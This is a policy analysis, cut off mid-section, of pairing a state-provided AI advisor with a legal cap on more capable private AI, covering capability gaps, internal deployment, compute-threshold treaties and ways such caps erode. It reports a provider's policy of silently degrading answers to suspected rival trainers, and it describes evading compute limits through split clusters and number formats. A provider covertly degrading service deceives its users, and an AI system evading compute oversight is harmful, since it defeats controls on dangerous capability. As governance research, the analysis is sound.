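# Universal public AI advisors combined with legal caps on more capable private AI

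## What a public floor and a legal ceiling on AI would be

A public floor and a legal ceiling on artificial intelligence (AI) can be combined in one policy. The floor is a highly capable AI advisor that the state makes available to everyone, for questions about a contract, a diagnosis or a ballot measure. The ceiling is a law that forbids private developers to build or use anything more capable. The public system would then set both the minimum and the maximum quality of AI available to anyone. The policy is attractive because the quality of a person's advice would no longer depend on wealth or employer, but it achieves this equality partly by denying better AI to people who could otherwise have it.

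The public floor is the level of AI capability that the state guarantees to everyone. The legal ceiling is the level above which the law forbids private development or use. The capability gap is the difference between the best AI that anyone has and the best AI that the public can use.

Let B be the capability of the best AI that anyone holds and P the capability of the best AI open to the public, so that the gap is B − P. A floor raises P but does not limit B. A ceiling at level C keeps B at or below C, provided that everyone obeys it and no government keeps something stronger for itself, but it does not raise P. The gap under such a ceiling is at most C − P, which is zero if the floor is also at C. Treating capability as one number is a simplification, since a model that proves theorems may still be poor at reading a lease.

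### The four combinations

Take a tenant who is fighting an eviction by a large property company, and suppose that both sides turn to AI.

Without a floor or a ceiling, the company's lawyers buy the strongest model on the market, and may also make a deal with a developer for one that is not publicly sold. The tenant types the question into whatever free product is available. The tenant may still do well if competition has made the free product good, but no law limits how much better the company's AI can be.

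With only a floor, the tenant gets a sound account of the lease, the deadlines and the possible defences from the public advisor. This helps, and may be enough to win a simple case. But the company's model is still better, and in a dispute the relative quality of advice matters as well as the absolute quality.

A ceiling alone stops the company from getting AI above the limit, but it doesn't guarantee the tenant access to any AI. Developers could sell models at the limit only to large firms, at prices no tenant could pay.

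With both a floor and a ceiling, the tenant and the company consult equally capable systems. The company still has human lawyers and more money, and it can run its system for longer.

### How developers make and hold models

That last advantage depends on how AI models work. To train a model, a developer has computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a huge body of examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, the processing work of AI chips. Specialists count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, or ten trillion trillion operations.

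The FLOP needed for a given level of ability fall as algorithms improve, a trend called algorithmic progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, expects more and more actors to be able to train their own models, both because of this trend and because hardware keeps getting cheaper and more powerful (MIRI, 2024).

Giving people equally capable models does not give them equal amounts of inference, the computation used to run a model. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) compares a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory with the heaviest use that a $200-a-month subscription allows over the same period. The laboratory's run uses 31 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter use), while the subscriber can use about 3 million. If more thinking time produces better answers, a public floor that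 guarantees everyone the same model but only a small amount of use leaves some inequality in place.

Distillation copies a model's ability without copying its weights. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers and gets some of its skill for much less than the stronger model cost to create. This complicates a legal ceiling, since developers could use one unlawful model to train many others. It can also make private providers wary of their users, and they can quietly degrade the access they grant. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, describes a policy that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted and then dropped in 2026. The policy allowed Anthropic to silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems.

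Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public ever gets it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies, which work at or near the highest capability reached so far, first use their best models in-house for weeks or months. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

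A ceiling that overlooks internal deployment can widen the gap, as an episode in June 2026 shows. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it could not provide its two most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from all users. Michael Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, called the order a de facto ban because it was nearly impossible to quickly restrict such widely used software by nationality. The department lifted the controls on Fable, the version for general use, on June 30. But the order named only those two models, and some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. If so, P fell for eighteen days while B kept rising. To limit B, a legal ceiling has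 to cover the models companies train and use in-house as well as those they sell.

### Advice and action

An AI advisor only answers questions and recommends actions, while an AI agent takes actions itself, such as running a program, filing a form or sending a payment. The difference depends mostly on the tools and permissions people give a model, and much less on its weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model taking 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Anyone can also use the same model as an advisor, for example by asking it about a lease.

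A ceiling on advisors alone would not keep advice equal. A company could build a much stronger agent, tell it to prepare a case file, and read the advice in the file. That advice would probably be better than the advice of any advisor with the same underlying ability, because an agent can search court records and try several drafts before choosing one. Capping agents alone also fails, because a firm with an uncapped advisor and enough employees to carry out its instructions effectively has a slow agent.

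A public system that only advises people, without acting for them, would still meet the guarantee. A government might prefer such a system, since a person would have to act on a bad recommendation before it could do harm. Some inequality would remain, because the property company's agents could prepare hundreds of evictions overnight while each tenant did the paperwork by hand. Equal advice may be most of what matters to a patient choosing between two treatments, but it is worth less to anyone facing an opponent who can act at scale.

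### Two separate origins

The idea of a public floor began as an argument about corporate power. In June 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders urged the US government to fund and direct its own AI models in their essay *On the Need for an AI Public Option*. The name echoes the "public option" in American health-care debates, a government insurance plan offered alongside private ones. Training a competitive language model then cost more than $100 million, which a government could afford but most organisations could not. Schneier and Sanders granted that public models might be lower in quality and slower to improve than private ones, but thought broader access was worth it.

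Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, proposed a federal agency that would offer AI models to all US consumers at a reasonable cost. It would resemble the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health-insurance programmes, but be far smaller. Private models would continue, and companies would have to match or exceed the public baseline of price, quality and ethical practice. The same month, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier described a standard that private services "must surpass to compete". In both essays, the public floor is meant to push private firms to improve, so a legal ceiling at the same level would stop them from surpassing the public standard as Schneier hoped they would.

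The white paper of the Public AI Network (2024), a coalition for publicly accountable AI, comes closest to the guarantee described here. The network wants universal access, free or at cost, to the AI capabilities people need to take part in public life. It also uses the word "floor" for the dependable price and quality that a public option would bring to a market prone to monopoly. Like the public advisors described here, its public models would exist alongside private ones.

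*The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Pascal at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, combines a public option with the kind of regulation that governs railways and power companies. The rules would stop chip makers and cloud providers from favouring their own AI businesses, and would require providers to serve all customers on equal terms. Sitaraman and Pascal want a competitive private industry because they think national security requires it.

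One passage of theirs comes closer to a cap. If AI with existential risks does appear, they write, it would be better for public-sector developers to encounter it before corporate engineers do, because the government could study it in a closed, classified facility and has decades of practice in guarding dangerous materials, while companies have incentives to release too early. This would put the public sector first but would not forbid private developers to follow. It also gives the public nothing, since a model in a classified facility adds to B but not to P.

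In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further than the earlier essays. If the two companies fail in the financial markets, the essay proposes that the US turn them into public laboratories and limit the resources spent on training according to public cost and benefit. But the limit is meant to address waste and environmental harm, and the proposal allows for private laboratories to continue. Konwinski, also in 2026, proposes an open research commons in response to concentration, and concedes that even a well-funded one would not match the largest companies' budgets.

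A different set of writers proposes ceilings, fearing that more capable AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. They include MIRI and Andrea Miotti. Froman calls Miotti's proposed treaty to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "rather draconian". Others would reserve the most advanced work for a consortium owned by several states, as in the MAGIC proposal. The newer literature on pacing, or deliberately controlling when developers build AI above a given level, starts from the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. The think tank IFP assessed that argument in 2026 and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI or what risks it would bring. It backed some preparatory steps but warned against deciding lightly to slow down.

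That case for slowing down doesn't depend on equal access, and the two motives can conflict. Someone who wants to forbid a capability because it is dangerous is unlikely to want the state to give it to everyone. Combining the two policies makes sense only if some level of AI is safe enough for universal use and still good enough to be worth guaranteeing.

Few people have proposed both a public floor and a legal ceiling. An early version is a reader's comment, signed "DangerousIntelligence", posted under Schneier's essay in March 2024. The reader argued that because a sufficiently intelligent system could kill everyone, letting companies compete with a public model is not enough, and "the public option should be the only option". The reader suggested that private firms might buy research time at national laboratories. The proposal combines public development with a ban on private rivals, but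 its motive is safety, and it does not promise everyone the best model.

Two proposals from late 2026 come closer by tying what companies may use to what the public has. Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let laboratories use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. He wants more transparency and a less intense arms race, but admits that the rule alone would not be enough to pace progress. A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, built on a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that laboratories wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would require the company to release the model publicly during the wait, so that no model could help build its successor until it had been public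 for at least 90 days.

Patel's rule comes closest to combining a public floor with a legal ceiling, but it fully provides neither. It sets no fixed ceiling because the permitted level rises with every release, and a company could withhold a stronger model as long as it did not use that model to build the next one. It also doesn't guarantee public access, since the company still sets the price. The combination of a guaranteed public advisor and a legal cap at the same capability level is therefore an inference from two literatures, and most writers in each have not endorsed the half proposed in the other.

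### The position in December 2026

The public gets access to the best available AI mainly through companies. Anyone who pays can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted for work in those fields can use it. Their access differs from the public's only in what Anthropic lets them do with the model. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

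People can also run free models on their own hardware, and Schneier and Sanders said in August that these were only a few months behind the leading models. They say Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories. Under a voluntary scheme based on a June 2026 executive order, the US government can test new models up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners.

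The models that companies have not released are more capable than all of these. The America First Policy Institute put them about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. Some people who work with them doubt that they should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, and Parekh relays the debate inside both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Keeping them internal would leave the companies' own staff with the best AI in the world and the public with something weaker. Not training new ones would be a kind of ceiling, but a voluntary one that either company could lift at any time.

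## Whether public access stays equal without a cap

The argument that access to AI advice won't stay equal without a legal cap on private AI has three premises. The first is that some advice is valuable only if it is better than a rival's. The second is that whoever has better private AI can use it to make money, spend the money on compute, and use the compute to get still better AI. The third is that the public model cannot catch up. If all three are true, the gap between public and private AI persists or widens in the disputes where it does the most harm.

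The premises come from separate debates about competition between AI developers, rivalry between the United States and China, and the prospects of open models. Combining them to argue for a cap is an inference, and each premise can be disputed.

### Where a rival's better advice costs the user something

A patient asking an AI advisor about a rash, or a child using one to learn fractions, loses nothing if a stranger has a better advisor. Their benefit depends on P, the capability of the public model. A litigant's result depends more on P − B, where B is the capability of the best model an opponent may hold. If P and B both rise by ten points, the patient is better off and the litigant is in roughly the same position as before. For the litigant, the advisor is largely what economists call a positional good, one whose value depends on how it compares with what others have.

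Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give algorithmic trading, law and entertainment as examples of such competition. A trader with a slightly faster system can exploit a tiny mispricing before anyone else, so a small lead can earn a great deal. Haggling works similarly, since every dollar that better advice wins for the seller comes from the buyer. In cyber conflict, an intruder needs only one hole that the defender's tools have missed.

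But few disputes are purely positional. A tenant who can prove that the rent was paid has a good case whatever software the landlord uses, and once both sides' advisors have found every argument in a four-page lease, a more capable advisor can't find any more. Negotiators can also often reach a deal that benefits both sides. Pilz and colleagues note that a market can grow even while its leaders take an outsized share.

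Some uses that seem harmless can also become positional. Two patients compete if their advisors recommend the same scarce treatment, and a pupil who wants one of a hundred university places has to outdo other applicants. Still, the premise is much stronger for courts, markets and computer networks than for most clinics and classrooms.

### How a lead can pay for the next one

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, explains how a lead in compute can grow. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Revenue and investment pay for the chips, and the cycle speeds up as AI does more of the research. Anthropic was writing about countries and arguing for export controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors, but the same mechanism could operate between a private laboratory and a public one.

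Anthropic's chief executive thinks the loop has started. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. The company's August risk report was more measured. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production software, and AI had made research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe it had doubled the speed of research.

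Speeding up research work doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which many copies of an automated researcher work around the clock on software improvements that produce better automated researchers. They add that limited compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could weaken the effect. They consider the evidence for such a loop limited but find at least some speed-up plausible.

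Companies also have a financial reason to sell access to their best models, since a laboratory that withholds its best model gives up income it could spend on chips. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) called it plausible that the Mythos generation would be the last that anyone could buy, and a reader raised this objection. Nardo put the chance at perhaps 10% and replied that laboratories could keep growing for a while on existing models, show investors private demonstrations, take government money or find other lines of business. Anthropic's decision to sell Fable 5.2 to the public in November fits the reader's objection better than Nardo's prediction, though it doesn't show that the company sells its best model.

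### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues examine what happens to leaders and followers as training gets cheaper. They define compute efficiency as the relation between what a developer spends on training compute and how well the resulting model performs. Cheaper chips and better algorithms improve it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

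Such gains lower the cost of training a model with a given capability, so more developers can afford to train one (the access effect). They also let a developer train a more capable model on the same budget (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer with constant budgets: large investors who push the frontier, companies that spend substantially without trying to lead, and individuals or academic groups with little compute. At first, only the large investors can train a model with some capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the companies can too, and eventually so can the individuals and academic groups. But the same efficiency gains have meanwhile taken the large investors beyond X, so they are still ahead even though everyone can do more than before.

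Cheaper training does not necessarily close the gap between a leader and a follower. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of E × I, where E is compute efficiency and I is the amount invested, so that every tenfold increase in the product adds the same number of points. The gap is then proportional to log(I_leader / I_follower), because E is the same for both and cancels out. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would stay the same number of points behind even if efficiency rose a thousandfold.

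Pilz and colleagues reach their result by assuming that budgets stay constant, everyone shares the efficiency gains, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and may keep some discoveries to themselves, which widens the gap. But they also sell access to their models, so a follower can get close to the frontier without training a model.

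A legal ceiling would block the performance effect but not the access effect. Pilz and colleagues discuss a natural counterpart, a performance ceiling, where extra compute hardly makes a model more useful. Software for reading handwritten digits reached one in the early 2000s, with accuracy above 99%. Followers can then catch up because the leaders can barely improve. Applying this to a legal ceiling is an inference, but it is probably the best argument for capping private AI as well as providing public advisors. Even at such a ceiling, leaders could keep customers locked into their products or run many more copies of an equally good model.

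### Whether a public model could catch up

A public laboratory with a small budget would be much like today's smaller AI companies. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho considers three ways to make up the difference.

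Ho doubts that poorer laboratories will innovate faster than the richest ones, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute and the richest laboratories can pay for the best researchers. A shortage of compute can still push researchers towards efficient methods, as it seems to have done at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Public developers could also try to keep up by copying the leader. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and in that time the leader could keep improving its own system, including by copying others.

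Distillation helps followers most. Ho guesses that it can cut compute needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and the savings shrink when a model has to be good at everything. When developers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, the score on a mathematics competition test fell from 79.8% for R1 to 72.6% for a version with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% for one with 1.5 billion. Leaders can also prevent distillation by keeping their best models to themselves.

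SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives more reason for hope. It compared models on a composite of benchmarks and found that open models matched the closed model that started each generation in half the time they had needed in the previous one. If this continues, followers might keep pace even if the frontier advances much faster. However, SemiAnalysis measured the time taken to match the first model of each generation, and the leader could have released several better models by then.

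Ho's conclusion is also about compute, and a government need not be short of it. A state willing to match the leaders' spending, or to buy everyone access to the best commercial model, would avoid much of the disadvantage. So the premise that a public model cannot catch up is too strong, though it probably can't do so cheaply or without the leaders' cooperation.

### The gap as a lag

Suppose the public model is always as capable as the best private model was L years earlier, and call L the lag. Suppose also that the best private model improves steadily by g points a year on a capability index. At time t the private model scores gt and the public model scores g(t − L), so the capability gap is gL. With g = 10 and L = 0.5, the gap is 5 points.

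If AI-assisted research doubles g to 20 while the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 7.5 points after three months and 10 after six, where it settles. Keeping the gap at 5 points would require cutting the lag to three months. A law that fixed the lag in months would therefore permit a larger gap whenever progress sped up.

Whether the lag shortens by itself depends on who gets the new methods. In the logarithmic version of the Pilz model, everyone shares the efficiency gains, so doubling g halves the time a follower needs to reach the leader's old level, while the gap between their current levels stays constant. If the speed-up comes from a model that only its developer can use, followers don't get that benefit. Secret internal use matters for this reason, and some proposals target it by requiring laboratories to release a model before using it to build the next one.

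Nardo also argues that if AI progress keeps accelerating, a fixed delay in access gives insiders a growing advantage. The post uses a forecasting model's estimates of how much AI will speed up software research to compare insiders at a leading laboratory with outsiders whose models are three months older. In June 2028 the insiders work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and the outsiders about twice as fast. By May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84, so the insiders' advantage grows from 1.4-fold to twentyfold. These numbers are speculative, and Nardo expects them to overstate the difference, because outsiders will often work on problems where AI helps less.

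A cap stops private models from improving beyond a set level. Once private developers reach that level, the public model will catch up in a period equal to its lag, provided that it keeps improving.

### How large the gap is

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show roughly what a government could offer without training a frontier model or paying for access to one. Epoch AI found that, from January to late May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. The previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

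Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better, which favors the open models. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. With that lag, 8 points in half a year implies a g of about 16 points a year.

Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. It later found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, was about as capable overall as a US model from the previous December.

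The lag may have shortened in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, on a different set of tests.

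A model only a few months behind the frontier can still be much less capable, because the frontier moves in jumps. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, scored 60. In July, Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment, while top US models averaged 76.2%. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to always be catching up but warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities they lack.

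All these comparisons leave out the time that laboratories hold models before release. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it to the public, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get* by the safety group Redwood Research. Redwood thought that competition had since made companies release models fairly soon after training and testing them.

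The Mythos models complicate that view. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that early customers were already trying one. Seventy-five days later, on June 9, the public got its first model of that class, Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*). Even then, Axios reported that Fable passed some high-risk requests to a weaker model.

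In August, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal system that it used heavily for coding and agentic work and had no plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions that are not meant for release. Anthropic had seen a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, so it had better AI for those tasks than the public did, whatever the reason.

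Some results have come first from models that the public could not use. OpenAI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with an unreleased model. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that access to Mythos Preview had helped the Firefox browser's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

A public advisor built on open weights would have both delays. If open models trail released ones by six months, and released ones trail internal ones by the two months that the America First Policy Institute estimated for early 2026, the public is eight months behind the internal models. At 16 points a year, that gap is nearly 11 points. The delay is longer in some countries. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 model releases by four US companies, notes that developers have sometimes released models later in the EU and UK, or not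 at all.

### When a moving gap is tolerable

If public AI stays six months behind the best private AI, everyone has in June what the best-equipped company had in December. This works well for a patient or a pupil, because the advice they get keeps improving. It may also be acceptable in a dispute simple enough that the public model already finds everything relevant.

The same lag is harder to accept where a temporary lead has permanent results. A court won't rehear an eviction case because the tenant's advisor has improved since the hearing, and a bank can't count on recovering stolen money once its defences catch up. Losses can therefore accumulate even if the gap doesn't grow.

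In security, though, a lag can protect the public. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to detect and block attacks that use weaker ones. But they caution that some technologies favour the attacker. For example, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

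Defenders may be able to manage with models at the public level. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defenders also control their own networks and can change the software, advantages that don't depend on a better model. But attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and its developer cannot enforce safeguards on their copies.

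Timing can matter more than the quality of the defender's AI. Epoch researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A better public advisor would not have protected those users unless the updates had also reached them faster.

Defences that rely on public AI are most likely to be enough when attackers are limited to the same level of AI, which favours a cap. But a cap would also take away defenders' head start. If one had kept Anthropic at the public level in the spring of 2026, Firefox's developers could not have used Mythos Preview to find those bugs before a comparable model became public.

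## Defining the cap by training compute or measured capability

A legal cap has to be defined by something officials can measure. Most proposals use training compute, because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the chips in use. The main alternative is to test models and forbid any that score above a set level. Tests measure capability more directly, but they can only be run after a model has been built.

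### From operations to a legal trigger

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 1.7 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP, or about 10^24. An inspector can reach a similar figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time in seconds.

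The law also has to define what counts as training compute. Chips perform more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers, so developers could evade a limit that covered only one number format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the format used, whichever is higher. It also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches for better settings as training, which makes it harder for developers to avoid the limit by calling part of a run something else.

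Thresholds already in force impose duties on developers rather than banning models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. But Caputo expects the FLOP figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, since it gives officials with limited staff a clear cutoff.

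### Oversight above one line, prohibition above another

A ban can use the same count with a second, higher threshold. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes this for a world in which a single international body would have the sole right to train advanced AI. Other developers would face audits and strict reporting above a "Frontier Threshold", and training would be illegal by default above a higher "Horizon Threshold", which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues chose compute because chips are physical objects, cloud companies already record how customers use them, and every AI design needs them.

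*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) puts a similar scheme into treaty language. States would regulate systems above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and prohibit those above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24. The prohibition covers developing, possessing and using such systems, and applies to armies as well as companies. GPT-4 was already on sale, but training it had taken more than ten times the permitted compute, so the treaty would have outlawed it and any public advisor would have had to be weaker.

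The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. Runs between those thresholds need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the further training of a finished model. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at registered and monitored sites. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

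Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, not to equalise access, but their draft treaty implies a kind of public floor. People could keep using the models that existed when it took effect, at whatever price the owners charged. This floor would be hard to remove because by mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many with open weights that no treaty could recall. A public advisor could still look up this year's housing law without breaking the limit on post-training, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights.

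The draft would still leave a capability gap, because it restricts training much more than use. A company with a better unreleased model could keep it for its own staff, and rivals limited to 10^24 FLOP might need years to match it. To guarantee equal access, a government would have to add a rule requiring the company to release the model or stop using it.

Some other proposals set the prohibition higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four named a figure. These were the MIRI draft and three 2025 proposals, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The limits in these four proposals and the two 2023 papers are as follows.

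| Proposal | Oversight above | Prohibition above |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | no figure | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | no figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |

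The thousandfold range exists partly because no one knows much about the scale at which models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a figure slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model in 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on unregistered hardware makes the limits on training harder to break in secret. An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second, so sixteen of them can perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, and at 40% utilisation the cluster performs 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate it reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, 10^23 in about six months and 10^24 in about five years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore easily pass the monitoring line without telling anyone, but would need years to reach the ban.

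Scher and colleagues give shorter times of 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed. Together, these assumptions make training 2.5 times as fast.

Several small clusters could also share the work. A hundred groups of 15 chips, each just under the limit, would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three weeks if the connections between them caused no delay, though real connections slow training down. The draft counts chips that are networked for a joint task as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but it might be hard to notice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines this kind of evasion and recommends requiring clusters with a lot of chip memory to register even if their speed is under the limit.

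### How the cap erodes

Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models every year. If efficiency triples yearly, it rises 27-fold in three years, so a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would then take 10^24. Small clusters could also train more capable models. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform 2 × 10^23 operations. In three years, that would be equivalent to 5.4 × 10^24 at today's efficiency, more than DeepSeek-V3 took to train.

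Efficiency may be rising much faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several capability levels, it tracks over time the least compute any model had needed to reach that level, then averages the trends using subjective weights. By that measure, the compute needed halves every two months.

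| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^27 today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10^27 FLOP | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.7 years |

At the fastest rate, then, the strictest prohibition in the earlier table would permit what the loosest permits now in less than two years.

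These projections may overstate what developers could do under a cap, because some methods help large training runs far more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10^25. It also cites research that attributes most of the measured progress in pre-training, the main first stage of training, to a handful of such algorithms. Developers held at 10^24 FLOP would miss any gains that appear only above that level. Trailing developers also learn from stronger models through distillation, and a cap would cut off the supply of new stronger models.

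### Whether a cap slows the research that erodes it

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a low enough cap might slow algorithmic progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of all the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

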